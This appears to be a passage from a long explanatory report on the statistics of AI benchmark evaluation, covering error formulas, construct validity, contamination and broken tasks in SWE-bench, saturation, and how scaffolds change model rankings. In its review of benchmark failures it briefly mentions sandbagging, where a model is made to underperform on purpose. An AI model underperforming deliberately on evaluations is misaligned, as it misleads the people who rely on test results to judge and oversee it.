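*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued in February 2026 as AI 800-3, makes the same distinction for AI. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a suite. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions that the suite represents. The shop's engineers need only benchmark accuracy when they rerun old tasks to check that a change broke nothing. But the shop needs generalized accuracy to decide whether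 to let the agent answer customers, because customers won't send exactly those 100 messages.

The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly the same, but their uncertainties differ. Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three suites: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks from BIG-bench) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in several languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, shows wider margins of error for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, because those margins also account for chance in which questions were included in the suite. A clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy can therefore be unclear in generalized accuracy.

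Suppose model A always answers 55 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and the other 45 incorrectly, while model B does the reverse. A will lead by exactly 10 points every time the test is repeated. But as an estimate of A's lead over the wider population of questions, that figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so B could well lead on another 100 questions of the same kind. If A had instead been slightly better on every question, the choice of questions would hardly have mattered.

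Many evaluators report the standard error as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST points out that this is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The study's alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every AI model. It gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. It also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

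The same method can separate inconsistency across attempts at one question from inconsistency across questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results on the penguin task, but results varied more between penguin questions than between fallacy questions. The penguin failures therefore came more from particular questions that the models kept missing, and the fallacy failures more from chance on each attempt. The shop's two imaginary agents that both averaged 90% differed in the same way.

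### The error in a suite's average

Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that combines the two sources of error. Let M be the number of tasks and N the number of runs of each task. If a system passes a task with probability p, its pass rate over N runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, as it did for the broken-zip complaint. This is the within-task variance. Tasks also differ in p, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of p across the whole population of tasks. If the M tasks are independent random draws from that population, then:

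variance of the suite's average = (τ² + average within-task variance) / M

More tasks reduce both parts of the variance, but more runs reduce only the within-task part because they give no information about tasks outside the suite. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so the variance doesn't include τ². The standard error is the square root of the variance.

For example, an agent might succeed with probability 0.9 on half the tasks in a suite of 100 and 0.3 on the other half. Its average is 60%, and each task's probability is 0.3 away from that, so τ² is 0.3², or 0.09. The variance of a single run is 0.09 on the easier tasks and 0.21 on the harder ones, which averages 0.15. With one run per task, the variance of the score as an estimate for the wider population of tasks is (0.09 + 0.15)/100 = 0.0024, and the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce the 0.15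 to 0.015 and the standard error to 3.2 points, but more runs on the same 100 tasks cannot bring it below 3.0 points.

| Test | Error for the fixed suite | Error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |

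An agent with a 0.6 chance of success on every task would also have an error of 4.9 points after one run per task. Ten runs per task would cut its error to 1.5 points, because its τ² is zero.

Testers who count every run as a new task will think their results are far more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the formula gave 7.3. The mistaken figure kept shrinking as the number of runs grew, although the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

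The formula depends on random sampling, which few suites use. SWE-bench Verified takes all 500 of its tasks from 12 software projects. If an agent does unusually well on one project's code, it will probably do well on many of the tasks, and the suite then provides less information than 500 independent tasks would. The research group Epoch AI adds that all the problems are in Python, that most would take an engineer less than an hour to fix, and that the results may not carry over to private companies' code.

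### Do the tasks measure the ability in the name?

A suite of tasks can give a precise average score without measuring what it is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. Similarly, they can't directly observe "reasoning" or "safety" in an AI system and have to infer them from its performance on tasks.

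*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 522 using keywords and a language model. Then 29 experts read those papers and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators claimed.

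| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Creators defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Tasks were complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Creators chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Creators took all tasks from whatever data was at hand | 12.3% |
| Creators did so for some of the tasks | 27.0% |
| Creators reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Creators gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

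Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. This isn't necessarily a fault, since creators can state which meaning they chose. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because readers of most of these papers can't tell whether a two-point lead is larger than chance would produce.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also stops at 2024, leaves out most benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight.

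Using readily available tasks can weaken a benchmark in ways that aren't obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score gives little evidence of how well it handles larger ones.

They also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its creators also presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic too, so a model can lose the same mark by misreading a question as by reasoning badly. To claim more than skill at school mathematics, researchers would need to measure reading comprehension and arithmetic separately.

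Another way to check validity is to compare how models rank on different benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models should rank in a similar order on both, and that order should be less like their order on reasoning tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

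Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models in a similar order. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other knowledge tests. A buyer can use the benchmarks to see which model is generally stronger, but a high "reasoning" score is weak evidence of a separate talent for reasoning. The researchers did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on all of the tests.

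Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Models' rankings on different benchmarks for bias, for detecting unsafe content or for refusing harmful requests were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because "bias" covers many kinds of behaviour and a model can be fair in one way and unfair in another. But a company that picks a single bias benchmark and reports a good score has shown little about bias in general.

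One widely reported bias score, accuracy on the benchmark BBQ, seems to depend heavily on reasoning. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

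A shared scoring format was also a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks' rankings would be than a shared subject, and the effect was strongest for benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Tests of refusal and over-refusal worked more as their designers intended. Researchers invented over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, and models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other.

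### Contamination and broken tasks

Even a valid suite can become invalid after its release through contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the suite's questions or answers. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code, and many suites are built from the same material.

SWE-bench Verified, which Bjarnason and colleagues used for their repeated runs, is a well-documented case. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older suite and keep the best 500. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives its reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original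 programmers' fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. That makes at least 82 faulty tasks among the 500, or 16%, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

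The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that has memorized the original code can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a setting required by the hidden test was added to the Django software in about version 4.1. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, so old scores can't be corrected for it.

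OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which software agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. If about 30% are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of a score, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, perhaps because some tests let incomplete repairs pass. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

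Keeping the questions secret is the obvious way to prevent contamination. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a faulty question in a secret suite could go unnoticed for longer, because outsiders can't check it as they could check SWE-bench's public tasks.

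### Saturation

A suite is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems and their scores are close to the highest that seems reachable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap. They called this ratio R and defined a saturation index as e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its error and near 0 when it is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

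That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. They used the square root of the number of questions so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would not dominate. Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a suite of 400 questions. The researchers' method treats the suite as if it had 20 questions and gives an index of 0.93, which is very high saturation. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.24, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

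Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend by age alone was too weak to rule out chance. In a fuller analysis that included other features, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower index. Benchmarks with private test questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

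A saturated suite can still show whether agents are good enough to use, even though it no longer helps rank them. If a suite of refund requests is sound and every agent on the market passes 99% of it, the agents can probably do that job, and the shop can choose by price.

Comparisons become harder when developers move on to other tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian developers' models had their best results. A missing score doesn't show that a model did badly. Developers may leave a test out because it is saturated, it costs money to run, or their model does better on another test.

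### What an average hides

A suite normally gives every task equal weight, even though customers make some kinds of request more often than others. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 tasks are routine and 20 concern faulty goods, and the agent passes 95% of the routine tasks and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 88%. If half of the real requests concern faulty goods, it will succeed on only 77.5% of requests. The shop can correct for this by scoring each group separately and weighting the results by its actual traffic, but the 60% comes from only 20 tasks, so its standard error is about 11 points.

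An average score can also rise while a model gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on business tasks. They tested it in five areas, including retail and banking support, with about 100 tasks in each. The average score rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points in every area, but the model did worse on 126 of the 507 tasks, better on 291 and the same on 90.

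Some of those 126 declines are surely due to chance. Only 164 of all the changes, up or down, were larger than the usual margin of error for a single task. Still, a bank that saw only the 14.5-point rise in banking support would not know that pass rates fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks. It should find out whether any of the real declines involve something like a stolen card.

The average also didn't show that the training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. With five attempts per task, the trained model was no longer clearly more likely than the original to succeed at least once, and with 20 attempts their chances were almost the same.

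### Why people still use benchmarks

Benchmarks remain popular for practical reasons. Eriksson and colleagues write that developers see them as cheap and quick and can run them repeatedly while a model is still in training. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, argues that automatic scoring handles large numbers of results and applies similar tests to different models. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nguyen argues that others can quickly check a claimed result because researchers share code and standard test data. However, scores can shift when another team writes its own version of the software.

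The criticism partly depends on these advantages. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks stayed the same and anyone could inspect them. A tester who relies on informal impressions also makes mistakes, but leaves nothing for others to check.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and list many ways benchmarks fail. They chose works that mainly criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each failure is. Some of the problems would remain even if the questions were perfect. A developer can make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a one-time test of a model on its own doesn't show how it behaves among people and other software. High scores can also be expensive. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well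 on a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI.

The shop can reasonably use a public suite to cut a long list of agents to a short one, provided the gaps between their scores are larger than the errors on those gaps and the suite isn't saturated. But the scores don't reliably predict how many customers will get the right refund. To estimate that, the shop could test the agents on 100 past requests drawn at random from its own records. The requests would come from a known population, so the formula for the error would apply, and if the shop had never published them, they are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

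## How should a testing budget be divided among runs, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks?

A random sample of past requests is enough to estimate how well one finished agent will serve the shoe shop's customers. But if the shop's engineers haven't settled on an agent and expect to rewrite their scaffold several times, they need to rent the model that will do best in whatever scaffold they end up with. Say their budget covers 200 runs of each candidate model. They could use 200 different requests, repeat 50 requests four times each, or try 50 requests in each of four scaffolds. These plans reduce different errors, and the best plan reduces the largest one.

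### Runs or tasks

For a single system, the choice is between runs and tasks. The formula for the error of a suite's average implies that a fixed number of runs goes furthest when each run uses a new task. Repeats are worth paying for when tasks are expensive to write. A standard result in survey sampling gives the number of repeats that produces the smallest error for the money:

runs per task ≈ √[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (average within-task variance / τ²)]

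The agent that passed half its tasks with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.3 had a within-task variance of 0.15 and a between-task variance, τ², of 0.09. If an expert charges $20 to write and check a task and a run costs $1, the formula gives 5.8, or about six runs per task. If the shop can take tasks from its own records for $1 each, the formula gives 1.3, so the shop should run each task once. These calculations apply to estimates of performance on the wider population of tasks. If the estimate covers only the fixed suite, the only way to reduce the error is to do more runs.

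### Generalizability theory

Scaffolds and benchmarks are further sources of error, and generalizability theory can handle any number of sources at once. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a book on the theory in 1972, which dealt with people's test scores. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the essay question and the marker. An examiner wants to know how much the mark would change with another question or marker.

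An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are used to distinguish. In the exam it is the pupil, and for the shop's engineers it is the model. Conditions that could acceptably vary, such as the tasks or the scaffold, are called facets. The analyst collects scores under many combinations of conditions and splits their total variance into variance components. Some components come from a single source, such as some models doing better everywhere or some tasks being harder for every model. Others are interactions, such as one model doing unusually well in one scaffold.

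In a "generalizability study", the analyst estimates these components, then uses them in a "decision study" to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be. Averaging over several conditions divides the matching component by the number of conditions, so using four scaffolds instead of one cuts the model-by-scaffold variance to a quarter.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three language models use a scale from 0 to 5 to mark 120 letters in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each model marks every letter five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, which makes 7,200 marks. When one model repeats its marking with one wording, the marks agree very well, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the largest source of error in measuring the letters is that different models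 rank them differently, and repeating the marking with one model cannot reveal this, however many repeats are run.

Which components count as error depends on the decision. A harsh marker who takes half a point off every letter doesn't change their order, so the harshness is harmless for a relative decision but matters for an absolute one. The theory has a coefficient for each kind of decision, and both run from 0 to 1:

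relative coefficient = signal / (signal + relative error)

absolute coefficient = signal / (signal + absolute error)

The signal is the variance between the objects' average scores over all acceptable conditions. Relative error is the variance that can change the objects' order. Absolute error also includes variance that shifts all the scores together, so the absolute coefficient is never higher than the relative one.

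For a single mark by one model with one wording, Kishore gets a relative coefficient of 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.67. Repeating the mark five times raises the relative coefficient only to 0.78. Using four marks instead, from two models with two wordings each, raises it to 0.88.

### Ranking models over tasks and scaffolds

The shop's engineers can treat their problem the same way, with models in place of letters. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the relative coefficient for a ranking of models when every model attempts the same n tasks in each of a scaffolds. Writing V for a variance component:

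reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/a + V(residual)/(n × a)]

Task difficulty and average scaffold quality don't appear, because a hard task or a weak scaffold lowers every model's score.

These variances are on the log-odds scale because percentage points are awkward to work with near 0% and 100%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so a 50% chance of success is 0, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. The residual variance covers the luck of a single pass-or-fail result, and the standard statistical model for such results fixes it at π²/3, or about 3.29.

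Suppose the model variance is 0.5, the model-by-task variance is 0.2 and the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.4. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.004 + 0.4 + 0.066), or about 0.52. Most of the error comes from the model-by-scaffold variance, which more tasks cannot reduce.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 50 | 0.516 |
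| 200 tasks, one scaffold | 200 | 0.545 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | Unlimited | 0.556 |
| 12 tasks, four scaffolds | 48 | 0.730 |
| 100 tasks, two scaffolds | 200 | 0.696 |
| 50 tasks, four scaffolds | 200 | 0.806 |

Forty-eight runs spread over four scaffolds are more informative here than any number of runs in one scaffold. Repeating 50 requests four times in one scaffold, as planned, would reach a reliability of 0.543 at best, and only if the whole residual were run-to-run luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.516 means the test orders about 75% of pairs of models correctly, and 0.806 means about 85%.

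The table leaves out the work of building the scaffolds. If each one takes an engineer two weeks, the shop might stop at two, since going from one scaffold to two gives more than half the improvement of going from one to four.

The absolute coefficient needs the components that the ranking could ignore:

absolute reliability = V(model) / {V(model) + [V(task) + V(model × task)]/n + [V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)]/a + [V(task × scaffold) + V(residual)]/(n × a)}

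Suppose the variance is 5 for tasks, 0.6 for scaffolds and 1 for the task-by-scaffold interaction. Running fifty tasks in each of four scaffolds then gives an absolute reliability of 0.57, compared with 0.81 for the ranking. With one scaffold, absolute reliability falls to 0.30. The same data can therefore be good enough for choosing a model but too weak to show that the model meets a fixed standard.

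### Estimates from 30,859 agent runs

Hardy and colleagues estimated the components from real evaluations. Most of their data, 29,923 runs, came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), maintained by researchers at Princeton University. HAL's nine benchmarks cover work such as web browsing, scientific programming and airline customer service. The HAL runs involve 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same network at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. As a check, they used runs from 13 benchmarks in the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks.

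Their statistical model starts with an average log-odds of success and adds an adjustment for each benchmark, task, AI model and scaffold, and for most combinations of them. They fitted it with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with mild starting assumptions and give a range of plausible values for each variance. When an adjustment is based on few runs, the method pulls it towards zero. They fitted the statistical model to each benchmark separately and then to all nine together, linking the benchmarks through the AI models and scaffolds that several of them share.

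Rankings of whole systems were reliable on every benchmark, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for rankings of the models inside those systems ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
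| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Both sets of figures can be right because the same variance counts as signal for one claim and error for the other. A buyer of a finished agent gets the scaffold too, so the buyer wants the measurement to include differences between scaffolds. With the invented variances above, the signal for whole systems is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5, and the error with 50 tasks is only 0.09. This gives the system ranking a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.52 for the model ranking from 50 tasks in one scaffold. A leaderboard that ranks whole systems can therefore be a good guide for choosing among them but a poor one for choosing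 a model to build on.

**Changing the scaffold.** The researchers also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. The coefficient was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, where they use live websites. The estimates are rough, but their 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, and the one for CORE-Bench Hard starts at 0.631.

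A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. One estimate gives an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. An engineer who swaps scaffolds and gets the same average score should still check which tasks now fail.

Adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097. τ-bench Airline would gain that much, while Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain 0.005. Adding tasks can bring reliability above 0.75 only on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

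**Adding benchmarks.** Some models do especially well on one benchmark for reasons that don't carry over to others. This adds error to a ranking meant to cover varied agent work, and spreading the tasks over several benchmarks reduces that error. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, a ranking's reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

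Broad coverage can also be cheap. Running everything on HAL cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark was projected to cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. In a check that drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. However, models moved by about four places on average, and the top model was the same in only 83% of the draws. With 30 tasks per benchmark, it was the same in 99%. The smaller test could therefore produce a shortlist, but a buyer who needs the single best model should pay for more tasks.

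The researchers then compared their adjusted model ranking with four benchmarks outside the data. It ordered roughly 89% of model pairs the same way as the benchmarks did, against 73% for a ranking by simple average score. The adjusted ranking agreed more often on all four benchmarks, but with only six to 20 models on each, none of the differences was statistically clear.

Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues advise against using these data for absolute scores at all.

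### One model, two scores

A recent result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large a scaffold's effect can be. The test gives a system interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on it (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), but it needed a special setup to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

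ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

The gap was similar for an earlier version of the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard setup and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter. Moving to GPT-6.2 therefore added 7.6 points on the standard setup, while changing the setup added about 30. OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that gain to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

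The 100% score is closer to what a customer would get from software that keeps the model's reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface so that models can be compared. But a shared interface can still suit one model better than another, which is the model-by-scaffold interaction.

Testers can't measure the size of that interaction from Astra's scores alone. They would have to run several companies' models in both kinds of setup. If every model gained 30 points from retained reasoning, the standard setup would understate their scores but still rank them correctly, but if Astra gained much more than its rivals, the ranking would be wrong too.

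### How many tasks a comparison needs

When a buyer compares finished systems, scaffolds are no longer a source of error, and the buyer only has to decide how many tasks to run. Huang (2026) studied this decision in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, using public records of finished evaluations. Huang revealed the recorded results a few at a time, in many random orders, and checked how soon a tester could have reached the same verdict on two systems as with the full benchmark.

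The tester in these replays may declare one system better, declare that it isn't, or leave the comparison unresolved. The tester resamples the results so far many times and may reach a verdict only if at most 5% of the resamples point the other way. The sample must also cover every group of tasks, such as each software project in SWE-bench, in roughly the right proportion. Huang called a share of the tasks sufficient if wrong verdicts in either direction and verdicts without proper coverage each stayed within 5%, and no more than 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved.

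| Benchmark | Pairs of systems | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | Not reached at 95% | 55% | 35% |

No single fraction of tasks is enough for every benchmark. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, needs 15%, or about 88 of its 585 tasks. SWE-bench Verified needs 90%, mainly because many of its comparisons stay unresolved until most of the tasks have been run. With a quarter of its tasks, the tester made few wrong verdicts only because 94% of the comparisons got no verdict, so reporting the error rate alone would make the test look much better than it was.

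The figures for SWE-bench are probably too pessimistic for a buyer who cares only about which system scores higher on the full benchmark. Suppose a tester has seen 285 of 300 tasks and one system leads by 16. The last 15 tasks can't reverse that lead, but if the systems disagreed on 100 of the tasks seen, more than 5% of the resamples would still erase it, and the rule would leave the comparison unresolved. Resampling treats the tasks as a sample from an endless supply and ignores how few remain. Huang also tried a rule that accounts for the fixed number of tasks, but it uses a worst-case bound and was even more conservative.

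Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never covered the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the required proportions. At a threshold of 5 points, it led to the wrong verdict in four of the five cases where one system really was that much better. The evidence is thin, since it comes from just four systems, but the result makes sense because cheap tasks tend to resemble one another, and a system that is good at them may be poor at the rest.

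Huang's results show how closely an evaluation that stops early agrees with the completed benchmark, not how well a system performs on new tasks. Any faults in the benchmark also affect an early result that matches the full one.

### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Testers can also save money by choosing the most informative tasks. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, does not distinguish between them. In a simple version of item response theory, a statistical approach to exam questions, the information in a pass-or-fail task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 90%.

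*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Ndzomga tested the rule on the command-line suite Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of HAL's benchmarks, each time choosing tasks without using the results of the agents being ranked.

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks where it was usable. Agents' rankings on the remaining tasks correlated with their rankings on the full benchmark at 0.94 on average and 0.87 at worst. Random subsets of the same size often did nearly as well, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. For each new agent, the rule would save a median of about $447 across the six benchmarks with cost data.

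A new scaffold made predictions of agents' scores much less accurate but had little effect on predictions of their rankings. Ndzomga compared several ways of choosing tasks and used the best one for each benchmark. When other agents had already used the new agent's scaffold, the chosen tasks predicted about 90% of the variance in full-benchmark scores. When no earlier agent had used it, this fell to 65%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

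Suppose a suite has 100 refund tasks. Every agent passes the same 50, and no agent passes another ten. On the remaining 40, one agent passes 30 and another passes 20. Their scores on the full suite are 80% and 70%, but on the 40 informative tasks they are 75% and 50%. The 40 tasks rank the two agents correctly, but the scores on them don't estimate how often each agent gets refunds right. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

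The saving also depends on five to ten agents first attempting the full benchmark, so that testers know the pass rates, and stable results require about 15. The rule failed on SciCode because only four of its 65 tasks were suitable. As models improve, tasks in the middle band become easy and testers have to choose new ones. The data from Terminal-Bench cover only three and a half months of new agents.

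These rankings are compatible with Hardy and colleagues' finding that a new scaffold can reorder models. Ndzomga compares each agent's rank on a few tasks with its rank on all of them, without changing its scaffold. His result shows that tasks chosen using some systems can rank other systems, but not that a model that does well in one scaffold will do well in another.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

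The formula for ranking models treats the tested scaffolds as random draws from all the scaffolds a user might accept, but HAL's scaffolds are not random draws. Most of its benchmarks have a general-purpose scaffold and one or two that specialists built for that benchmark. If the shop will definitely use one of two known scaffolds, it can treat them as fixed, and its models' average advantages in those two scaffolds then count as signal. In Kishore's example, treating the three marking models as a fixed panel raises the relative coefficient for 12 marks from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to the judgement of those three models.

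A variance estimated from two or three scaffolds is also very uncertain. In Kishore's simulation, which has only three marking models, the estimated variance in their harshness is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. HAL has the same problem. In the joint analysis of its nine benchmarks, the model-by-scaffold interaction has a standard deviation of 0.36, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.61.

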